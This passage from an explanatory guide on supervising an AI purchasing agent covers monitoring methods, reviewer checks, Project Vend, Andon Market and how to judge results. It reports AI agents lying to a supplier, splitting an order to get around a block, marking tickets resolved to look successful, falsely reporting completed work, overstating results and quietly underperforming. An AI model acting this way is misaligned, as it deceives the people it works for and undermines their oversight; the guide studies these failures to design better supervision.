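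With these roles in place, the distributor can deal with Northside's complaint quickly. The director apologizes and repays the $6,000, and the head of finance subtracts it from the agent's savings. The IT manager checks whether the model still had the ban in its working text when it wrote the email, and asks the vendor whether the model had changed. The director stops the agent from negotiating with suppliers until they know the cause. Afterwards, she might have the software hold any email that mentions a rival offer unless the quote is attached.

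Whether she deserves criticism depends mostly on what she did beforehand. If she ran simulated negotiations and the agent never bluffed in them, she took a reasonable risk that turned out badly. If she relied on the written ban without testing it, part of the fault is hers.

The roles should stay the same if the purchasing agent later hands negotiations to other agents. One agent can lead by checking the others' emails, with the authority to stop them. But the lead can't repay Northside or decide that the company should give up on the target, so the managing director remains the owner of all the agents.

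## Monitoring the agent without checking everything

In the invented company, the lie to Northside Paper sat in the purchasing clerk's inbox until Northside complained. Anyone who knew the mandate and opened the email could have questioned it. But the agent makes 200 decisions a week, which lead to about 400 actions, mostly emails and small orders. The named owner can't review them all, so she has to decide which to look at and what to look for.

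### Watching the work or measuring the results

A delegator can monitor how the delegate does the work (behavior) or what the work produces (outcomes). In *Agency Theory* (1989), a review of research on this choice, Kathleen Eisenhardt expected organizations to rely on behavior when someone can spell out the right behavior in advance, as for a cashier, and on outcomes when those are easy to measure. Outcomes are a poorer guide when they depend heavily on luck.

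William Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, reduced the choice to whether the organization knows how the work produces the result and whether it can measure the result. The table applies his four cases to the invented company.

| | The company can measure the result | The company can't measure the result |
|---|---|---|
| It knows how the job should go | Monitor either one: matching invoices | Monitor behavior: inspecting the forklifts' brakes |
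| It doesn't know how the job should go | Monitor outcomes: finding the lowest price for tape | Neither works well: deciding whether to drop a supplier |

Ouchi's example of the last case was a research laboratory. He thought such organizations have to choose people who share their values and train people to share them. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the values its vendor trained into it, and Park's experiments suggest that a customer can't easily see or change those.

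An open-ended goal makes both the agent's actions and its results hard to check. A reviewer can compare an invoice payment with the written procedure, but no procedure exists for saving $300,000. Results arrive late and depend partly on chance. Suppose a company receives 300 deliveries of standard supplies a month, and 97% are normally on time. Nine are late in an average month, but chance alone will produce 14 or more in about 7% of months. A director who investigates whenever the number reaches 14 will therefore have roughly one false alarm a year. If the agent's new suppliers lower the on-time rate to 95%, the average rises to 15, but she will still miss the problem in about 36% of months because fewer than 14 deliveries will be late. More months of data would settle the question, but the company would keep paying for late deliveries while she waited.

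Behavior monitoring still works for part of the job. Nobody can write down the right way to save the money, but the mandate does prohibit several methods. A reviewer can usually tell in about three minutes whether an action broke a rule. Judging whether a permitted decision was wise takes about 15 minutes, by the earlier estimate.

### How people supervise agents now

The best data on supervision come from programming. Anthropic studied Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval, and people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them do so about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the share is above 40%. As noted earlier, experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

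The agent also stops on its own. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate of questions than Anthropic's. In almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 4.5%. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by the difference from Anthropic's rate and don't explain it. The two groups of users differ, and the two research teams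 may have counted questions differently. A company that relies on its agent to ask for clarification should count how often it does.

People also seem to supervise agents less on more complex tasks. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. The true figures are probably lower, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement when there was none.

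Logs can't show what people are thinking while they supervise. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers exercised much of their control before the agent started, by setting its permissions, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and those who noticed trouble in progress often relied on rough cues, such as a job running unusually long. Most of the oversight they described was reviewing the finished code, which they had found four ways to speed up. The table adapts each of these to purchasing.

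| Developers' shortcut | Version in the invented company | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The director approves a plan to renegotiate with six suppliers and doesn't read the emails | The agent bluffs in one of the negotiations |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the work is right | She sees that savings are up and deliveries are above the floor | The agent has used up a supplier's goodwill, which no test measures |
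| Skim for anything odd | She runs her eye down the weekly list of orders | Each order looks normal, but together they drop a supplier |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | She accepts its account of the paper market | The account is wrong, and nobody in the company knows enough to object |

Some developers varied the last shortcut by giving two agents the same job and trusting the answer if they agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents that run on similar models can make the same mistake.

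Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Most gave their agents small jobs, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems right for a prototype, where a mistake does little harm. One developer still read and approved every line of code that other people depended on.

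### Skill or complacency

Anthropic interprets its figures to mean that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. On this view, an experienced user resembles a manager who has learned which parts of an employee's work need attention.

The same figures could arise without any gain in skill. Anthropic points out that its default setting pushes beginners toward approval, and that experienced users may take on harder jobs that need more correction. Users disappointed by the agent may also have left before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group even if nobody's habits had changed. Users also interrupted for different reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help.

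Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic reason for pessimism about human monitoring. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer do the work lose the skill they need to take over, and people are bad at watching for rare faults. As the automation improves, operators get less practice and the cases that reach them get harder.

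*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent damages the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces more plans, messages and tool results than anyone can follow. People tire of requests for approval and start granting them by habit. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot errors. If developers train new models on those approvals, the models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve without thinking.

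Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. They accept that better tools would help, but explanations can also mislead people, and no screen design will keep someone alert after hours of approvals.

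Some steps of the argument are better supported than others. Decades of research on automation have found loss of skill and attention, but much of the evidence on AI agents consists of users' own accounts. One of the studies Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, which is a very different task from supervising a purchasing agent. The training loop is plausible, but they describe it as a potential problem and do not show that it has happened.

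Baumann and colleagues' data suggest that both sides may be partly right. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the work, so they had not stopped paying attention. Yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the results would fit if people corrected only the problems they could see.

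Neither set of logs can answer the question, because neither records how many important errors users could have caught. A better test would put known errors into the agent's work and compare how many new and experienced supervisors catch. If the experienced ones caught more while reading less, they would have learned where to look. Purchasing would probably be a harder test than programming. Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop differently where checking work takes as much expertise as doing it.

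### Serious failures can be the hardest to see

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of users' complaints about delegated work. The researchers used an AI classifier to search 163,487 Reddit posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases in which an agent carried out a job in a way its user didn't expect. It found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted them into 23 types within seven groups, which form the acronym MANDATE.

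The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the failures, was that the agent kept running without making progress. Ignored instructions accounted for 13.0%, departures from the expected course of work for 11.5%, and false reports about what the agent had done for 10.3%. One user measured an agent on how quickly it resolved customers' support requests. The agent learned to mark requests as resolved before customers confirmed that anything had been fixed, so it would have appeared to be doing well if the user had monitored only outcomes.

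Complaints on Reddit are a poor measure of how often each failure happens, so Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each participant read descriptions of five types of failure and rated how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Types rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Participants rated bypassing a security control or exposing private information as most serious. Excessive flattery, which 13 of 16 raters had experienced, is easy to notice because it appears in the agent's replies.

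These ratings describe what people expect to notice, not what they would catch in a test, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. People may also rate a failure as more serious because it sounds hard to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an agent by the problems people notice. Only one of 14 raters reported an agent exposing private information, but it may have happened to others without their noticing.

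Memory is also a weak guide. Asked to recall a failure of their own before reading the descriptions, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one. Together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types, yet after reading the descriptions, some participants recognized every type from experience. If the distributor's director asks her staff whether the agent has caused any trouble, she will probably hear about a few annoying episodes. She would learn more by asking whether it has ever contacted a supplier without a reason, reported an order it hadn't placed, or kept requesting quotes that nobody needed.

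Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who hadn't, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that they could cope, or they may have grown used to it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also sampled frequent users, so it probably missed people who stopped using agents after a failure.

### Software that watches the agent

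A second AI system can read everything the agent does and pick out what a person should see. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test how well models do this. It includes the two tests described earlier, on gaps in a specification and on decisions users later objected to. For a third test, the researchers changed five documented behaviors in each of 100 programs without making any existing tests fail. For instance, a program meant to accept only exact answers might now accept similar ones. Eight models compared each program with its documentation, and their scores for explaining the changes ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1. Because every altered program would have passed its existing tests, the results also show the danger in one of the developers' shortcuts.

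Longer records made monitoring harder. In the test based on users' objections, three of the models found relevant evidence in 67% of cases when the record was in the shortest third, but only 42% when it was in the longest third. Sun and colleagues' method, which groups related actions and links each to its source, raised the rate for the longest records by about 11 percentage points. A company can get some of the same benefit by giving the monitor one supplier's records at a time instead of a whole month's records.

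Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's Codex as a review step in five research tasks. In one, the agent's check of a connection to an outside service passed only because it had reused a stored reply. Codex disclosed the problem only with the review step, and the same happened in the other four tasks. Five selected cases can't show how often the review step would work. A similar problem could arise in purchasing if an agent reported that a supplier had tape in stock based on last month's email.

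Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that checks on success should use evidence from outside the model's own account. A monitor for a purchasing agent should therefore compare the agent's reports with the supplier's confirmation, the bank's payment record and the warehouse's receipt. Running the monitor on a different vendor's model would also be safer, since a copy of the agent might make the same mistake.

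Monitoring software can also block actions before they happen. Cursor, which makes the programming tool PocketOS was using when it lost its database, has an automated reviewer for actions that fixed rules don't cover. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation so the agent can try something safer. Only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer interrupt the user. The reviewer therefore saves people's time, but these figures don't measure how many harmful actions it lets through. An explanation can also help an agent get around a block, as the hypothetical purchasing agent did when it split a $7,200 order.

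Before delegating anything to a product, a buyer should check what it lets people see. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 12 of 30 agents offered no monitoring of their use, or only a notice when users reached a usage limit. Two agents that operate web browsers gave users no way to step in once a task had begun.

### What each kind of review catches

Suppose that 2% of the purchasing agent's 400 weekly actions, or eight, are out of bounds, and that large actions are no more likely than small ones to be so. Suppose also that a reviewer recognizes every out-of-bounds action she reads. Reading all 400 would take 20 hours at three minutes each. The table compares this with three cheaper methods, at the usual $120 an hour. For the last row, suppose that monitoring software flags 30 of the 380 smaller actions, including half of those that are out of bounds. That rate is invented, but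 it is a reasonable guess given AgentMonBench's scores.

| Weekly review (invented figures) | Time | Out-of-bounds actions found, on average | Cost of each one found | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 actions, 3 minutes each | 20 hours | 8 | $300 | Decisions that break no rule but are unwise |
| A random 40, 3 minutes each | 2 hours | 0.8 | $300 | Anything that happens only once |
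| The 20 largest, 10 minutes each | 3.3 hours | 0.4 | $1,000 | Lies, split orders and other small acts |
| 30 that software flags, 3 minutes each | 1.5 hours | 3.8 | $47 | Whatever the software doesn't recognize |

The random sample misses most bad actions, but it is more likely to catch one that the agent keeps repeating. A lie told once has only a 10% chance of being in the sample, but if the agent tells a similar lie every week, there is a 65% chance that at least one turns up within ten weeks. Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that agents often do repeat an overstep when they get the same job again. A random sample also gives a fair estimate of the overall rate of bad actions, which the other partial reviews can't provide. If the reviewer finds eight bad actions among 400 sampled over ten weeks, the true rate is probably between 0.9% and 3.9%.

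Reviewing the largest actions can be worthwhile despite its poor value by this measure, because a ten-minute review also catches orders that are within the rules but unwise. One bad $20,000 order could cost more than dozens of small oversteps. However, this method can miss harm that isn't reflected in an action's dollar value. The email that lost Northside's trust had no dollar value, so it would never have been among the 20 largest actions.

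### A monitoring plan for the purchasing agent

Combining methods covers more of these gaps than using any one method. The director already has to approve the 20 largest actions, so she reviews them before they take effect. Her deputy, the senior buyer, takes the rest of the work.

| Check in the invented company | Who does it | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 largest actions, before they take effect | Managing director | 3 hours 20 minutes a week | Prevent expensive mistakes |
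| The 30 actions that software flags | Senior buyer | 1 hour 30 minutes a week | Find likely breaches of the mandate |
| A random 20 of the 350 actions that nobody has flagged or held | Senior buyer | 1 hour a week | Find out what the software misses |
| Every dealing with one supplier, from first email to delivery | Senior buyer | 2 hours a month | Judge decisions that only make sense together |

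The weekly checks find about 4.4 of the eight out-of-bounds actions, but they take five hours and 50 minutes, and the mandate allows only four hours of staff time. The director would have to raise the limit or accept less monitoring. She should not save time by cutting the random sample, even though it finds only about one out-of-bounds action every five weeks, because it tests her assumptions about the agent and the software. Over ten weeks, the senior buyer should find about two out-of-bounds actions among the 200 unflagged ones he reads. If he finds ten, either the agent is breaking more rules than the director thought or the software is missing more violations.

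The monthly review is meant to find problems that don't show in any single action, such as a slow shift of orders away from a good supplier. It can also slow the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. The senior buyer could read the quotes and write down which he would accept before looking at the agent's choice. He and his colleagues should also keep negotiating some purchases themselves, because they will have to take over if the director stops the agent.

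Mitchell and colleagues would also not give oversight to anyone who benefits when the agent's proposals are approved. The managing director wants the savings, so it helps that her deputy does most of the checking, but he shouldn't receive a bonus based on them.

### Checking the reviewers

The plan depends on people reading carefully, and approval records alone can't show whether they do. Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests for permission, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate. If 98% of the purchasing agent's proposals are within bounds, an attentive director might approve 98% of them.

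*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes more useful evidence of whether reviewers examine an agent's proposals or approve them out of habit. A company can record how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether their screen shows what an action would affect and the likely consequences. It can also plant wrong proposals among the real ones, blocked from taking effect even if a reviewer approves them. If the company counts habitual approvals as human control, the agent has more freedom than company policy allows.

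In the invented company, the IT manager could add one wrong proposal a week to the director's 20. It might be an order with a cancellation fee in an attachment, or one from an unapproved supplier. If the director catches six of the first ten, she is probably missing many real errors too, though ten tests give only a rough estimate. She could then approve fewer orders at a sitting, or have the screen show cancellation fees beside the price. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance. Staff will have good reason to resent them if the company uses the scores in performance reviews.

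### When monitoring costs more than it saves

The weekly checks cost $700, or $36,400 a year, and the monthly review adds $2,880. Together they cost about $39,000, or 16% of the $240,000 the agent should save, before any fee for the monitoring software. Reading all 400 actions for breaches would cost $124,800, more than half the saving. The 50-hour weekly review of every decision, calculated earlier, would cost $312,000, so the company would lose money by delegating. About 38 hours of monitoring a week, roughly one full-time job, would use up the whole saving. A full comparison would also count as a saving the hours that buyers no longer spend placing orders.

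The cost of monitoring depends more on the number of actions than on the money involved. If the agent needed just as many actions to buy $900,000 of goods a year, the same monitoring plan would cost more than the $36,000 gained from a 4% saving. Small purchases are therefore appealing for trying out an agent because little can go wrong, but the agent is unlikely to save more than its monitoring costs.

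Even when the company can afford the total cost of checking, another hour of it may not be worth the money. Under the plan, staff leave 330 of the week's actions unread, including about 3.6 of the eight bad ones. Reading all 330 would take another 16.5 hours and cost about $550 for each bad action found. That is worth paying only if an uncaught bad action costs the company more than $550 on average. The director doesn't know that average at first, but she can estimate it from the bad actions her staff find. Her estimate will probably be too low if the most expensive ones are also the hardest to spot.

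Mittal and colleagues describe a user whose agent strayed from its instructions so often that watching it took several times longer than doing the work by hand. A director in that position can have the agent combine its orders so that there are fewer to check, or replace a written rule with a limit that software enforces, so that nobody has to look for breaches. If neither is enough, she can take back the goal and leave the agent only tasks whose results her staff can check at a glance.

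## Judging the results and deciding whether to widen the mandate

The managing director monitors the agent's work from week to week. When the mandate ends on December 31, she also has to decide whether the results justify renewing it, and on what terms. The best-documented attempt to judge an AI agent on a business goal is Project Vend, a small shop that Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025.

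### A shop with one goal

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces the instructions from the first phase. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to "generate profits" from a refrigerator and some baskets of stock, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, over Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

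The shop lost money over about a month. The losses were steepest after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others made similar requests. The agent quoted prices without research, bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

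Customers soon found they could talk the agent into discounts. One asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed this was an excellent point and said it would end discount codes, but started offering them again within days. On April 1, it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The agent did some things well, such as finding suppliers of unusual products and refusing orders for harmful ones. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business, but expected that better tools and instructions would fix many of the failures.

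The second phase, which Anthropic describes in another report titled *Project Vend* (2025), tested that expectation. Anthropic upgraded the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. New tools let it see what it had paid for each item, keep track of customers and orders, compare suppliers' prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its quoted prices higher and waits longer, but more realistic. A second agent took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts. A third, named Seymour Cash, managed the first and could set its sales targets and approve financial decisions.

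Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived, and the number of items given away halved. But the manager approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment, tripled the number of refunds, and doubled the number of store credits.

This could leave a shop worse off. Suppose it gives 100 discounts of $2, 10 refunds of $20 and 10 credits of $15 each month.

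| Cost per month (invented figures) | Before the manager | After the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $200 | $40 |
| Refunds | $200 | $600 |
| Store credits | $150 | $300 |
| Total | $550 | $940 |

Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of its manager, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. An owner who looked only at discounts would think the manager had been a success. Multitask theory predicts this mistake when a target covers only part of a job.

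Both agents also proposed deals that would have broken the law. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. It cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum. A person stepped in each time, so neither mistake cost the shop money or appears in its profits.

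### What made the shop better

Anthropic made overlapping changes to the model, the tools and the procedures, so we can't tell from the profits which change mattered. It lists the required procedures among the most effective changes, which is plausible because many of the early losses came from quoting prices without checking them. Anthropic doesn't say how the newer models would have done under the old instructions, or the old model under the new ones.

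Anthropic says the agent's results improved partly because its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, though many had moved on to other tricks. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tested the setups from both phases and talked the agent into bankruptcy, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This appears to be the vending operation in Wang and colleagues' collection that bought a live fish. Journalists trying to break a shop are harsher than ordinary customers, but the contrast suggests that some of the improvement in Anthropic's office came from employees pushing less for deals.

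Fully separating the effects of three changes means testing eight combinations of old and new. A shop that ran each combination for a month would need eight months, and its customers might lose interest before the end. A business can more easily change one thing at a time and wait for the results. If the distributor's director upgrades the model and rewrites the mandate in the same week, she won't know which change to credit for good results that spring.

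By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was much more positive. He told Fortune that the office vending machine had become "a bit boring" after six months, and he doubted that people could do much better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, does not report a comparison with a shop run by people. Petersson also has a commercial interest, because Andon Labs has since released Pion, a platform for handing businesses over to agents. Anthropic says that the agents still needed a great deal of human support in the second phase, including help with customer problems they had got into. It doesn't put a price on those hours, so we can't tell from the profit figures whether the shop would have covered the cost of its own supervision.

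### Andon Market

Andon Labs repeated the experiment on a larger scale with Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna's mission was to turn a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs as saying the agent could "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

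The agent designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It bought many candles, and it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for three days, and by late April the business had lost $13,000.

The agent gave a much more positive account. It told the Times that its mix of technology and warmth was resonating with customers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name 13 days into the project, reports growing revenue, deals with local artists and a book club. Revenue can grow while losses also grow, and a new shop's revenue starts from zero. The agent also forecast a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought that unlikely,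 and they were right, as the shop had still not made a profit in mid-August.

That month the agent recommended its first dismissal, of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent did so only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was a good fit. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

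By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model, according to a visiting reporter quoted on Slashdot. Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the account may not have paid all the shop's costs. Five months' rent is $37,500, and one full-time clerk at $24 an hour would cost about $21,000 over the same period. Together they exceed the $40,000 drop in the account, before any stock or AI fees. Unless sales covered the difference, which seems unlikely, the true loss was more than $40,000.

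It is also hard to tell how much of the result is due to the agent. For the experiment, the founders left out price tags so that customers would have to ask the agent what things cost, which probably put some buyers off. The staff also did much of the work. One clerk said it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. An employee, probably the same man, called the agent "a damn near non-entity" in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*.

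Andon Labs' purpose was different from the agent's. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, co-founder Axel Backlund says the aim is to understand how AI models behave in situations that will become common. By that standard, a shop that loses money can still be worth running. But the lease commits the founders to $270,000 of rent over three years, which would be a poor bargain if they wanted only a profitable shop. An ordinary company should test an agent on a goal it can withdraw without having to keep paying for years.

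### What simulated tests add

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs had built Vending-Bench, a test in which AI models run a simulated vending machine business. In a simulation, every model can start from the same conditions, and the test can be repeated many times. If, for example, an agent's profit typically varied by $300 from one run to the next, the average of 25 runs would typically be off by about $60. A real shop provides a single run, which nobody can replay with a different model.

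But a simulation contains only the situations its designers thought of. Few people writing a vending machine test would have included onion futures. Simulated customers don't get bored or tell each other what they've learned, and nobody has to stock the shelves. Anthropic says simulations "only get you so far", which is partly why it opened the shop.

Lichtenberg describes a short live trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused to buy firearms and edible insects, even when shown a forged letter from the hotel. Then dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event. The supplies arrived just in time, so someone who judged only the outcome would have passed the agent.

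Simulated tests are therefore better for rejecting an agent than for approving one. If the purchasing agent loses money in a replay of last year's quotes, it shouldn't get this year's budget. If it does well, the director still doesn't know how real suppliers will respond when the agent presses them.

### Why results are hard to judge

Early results can mislead in either direction. Andon Labs also gave an agent running on Google's Gemini a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. Less than a month after the café opened, Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, judged that the agent was driving it out of business. The café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves and on canned tomatoes that no dish used. Three days later, PYMNTS (2026) published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.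 Both judgments were premature, because much of the spending might have been on setup and many of the customers might have come out of curiosity. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI's running costs matched or exceeded sales.

A short deadline can also reward an agent for doing nothing. In December 2026, Andon Labs published results from 15 real online businesses that three leading models had invented and run. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started with $1,000 and had no human help. The table totals the sales and losses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

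| Model | Businesses | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. A model that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. Claude Fable 5.2 found some customers, which might matter more over a year, but 77 hours is too short to tell. The distributor's director would face the same problem if she judged the agent after a month, because an agent that had changed nothing would look safer than one that had started several promising negotiations.

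Results also need something to be compared with. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a method of training AI, a goal whose steps nobody could list. The researchers had a recent human method that two of the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results, and without the human method for comparison, a reader might have mistaken a small improvement for a success. A purchasing director rarely has such a comparison, since nobody knows what a good human buyer would have saved that year.

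Sometimes only an expert can tell whether the work is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both resulting studies. Finished work can look complete to anyone who doesn't know the subject, including a company that delegated the goal because it lacked expertise. The company also can't count on the agent to point out poor work, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it.

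### How much a clean record proves

An agent's record of breaking rules seems easier to judge than its results, since reviewers can simply count the breaches. But a clean record proves less than most people expect. Suppose reviewers check 300 independent actions and find nothing wrong. If each action has a chance p of being a failure, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution of

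(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p ≈ 0.01. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. The purchasing agent takes 400 actions a week, so a failure rate of 1% would mean four failures every week, and 300 clean checks can't rule that out. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives nearly the same answer as the full calculation.

| Checks with no failure | Failure rate still plausible | What that allows at 400 actions a week | Time needed at 20 random checks a week |
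|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4 failures a week | 15 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 failures every five weeks | Almost 3 years |
| 62,400 | 0.005% | 1 failure a year | 60 years |

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every failure. If they catch only 60%, 300 checks are equivalent to about 180 perfect ones, and the upper bound rises to 1.7%, or nearly seven failures a week. The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent. Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that an agent tends to repeat its behavior when it gets the same job again, so 300 orders for tape might reveal little more than the first few did. If the 300 actions are 30 situations repeated ten times, the upper bound could be close to 10%.

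The bound also counts all failures equally. Four misspelled emails a week would hardly matter, but the distributor lost a supplier over a single lie. A company of this size can't rule out rare, serious harm by counting actions without errors, so it must rely on limits that make such harm impossible or small.

### When the record stops counting

An agent's track record reflects the particular model, work and supervision involved. If any of these changes, the record becomes less useful as evidence.

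An updated model may make the agent better, but the agent will have different weaknesses. Andon Market's founders planned to switch to newer models as they came out, so the shop's first months would be weak evidence about its third year. The purchasing agent's mandate ends if the vendor changes the model. Before renewing it, the senior buyer can give the new model a file of saved decisions, including all those the old model got wrong, and compare the answers. This takes an afternoon or two, but it can't replace months of real work, because the new model might fail in ways the old one never did.

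A new task is a bigger change than it may look. Petersson told Fortune that agents do better in simple operations, and called the vending machine one of the best. His company's shop and café, which involve contractors, staff and city regulators, were still losing money when reporters last checked. A good record of reordering tape is almost no evidence that an agent can handle three-year packaging contracts. A larger volume of the same work can also be a new task, as it was in the Fortune trial when many requests arrived at once.

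An agent's record under close supervision is weaker evidence of how it will perform under looser supervision, because part of the credit belongs to the supervisors. People stopped the onion contract and the job offer in Project Vend, and people reminded Andon Market's agent of its own attendance policy. To avoid the masking that Azevedo describes, the director should count as the agent's failure every bad order she rejected and every forbidden action the software blocked.

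### A review with four possible outcomes

The director should write down what would count as success before she sees the results, because almost any year's figures include something that looks good. The head of finance starts the review by working out how much the company gained from the agent after all its costs, and how much it would probably have gained without it. The senior buyer then lists the breaches and near misses, with their causes where known. Finally, the director checks how much of the record comes from the current model, work and level of supervision, and chooses among four outcomes.

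| Outcome | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Widen the mandate | The gain exceeds the full cost, failures are few and understood, and the company could recover if the new freedom went badly |
| Keep it as it is | The agent is worth its cost, but the record is too short or the effects of its decisions haven't appeared yet |
| Narrow it | The harm comes from one part of the work, and a limit could prevent it |
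| Withdraw it | Supervision and losses cost more than the agent gains, nobody can judge the work, or a serious breach has no known cause |

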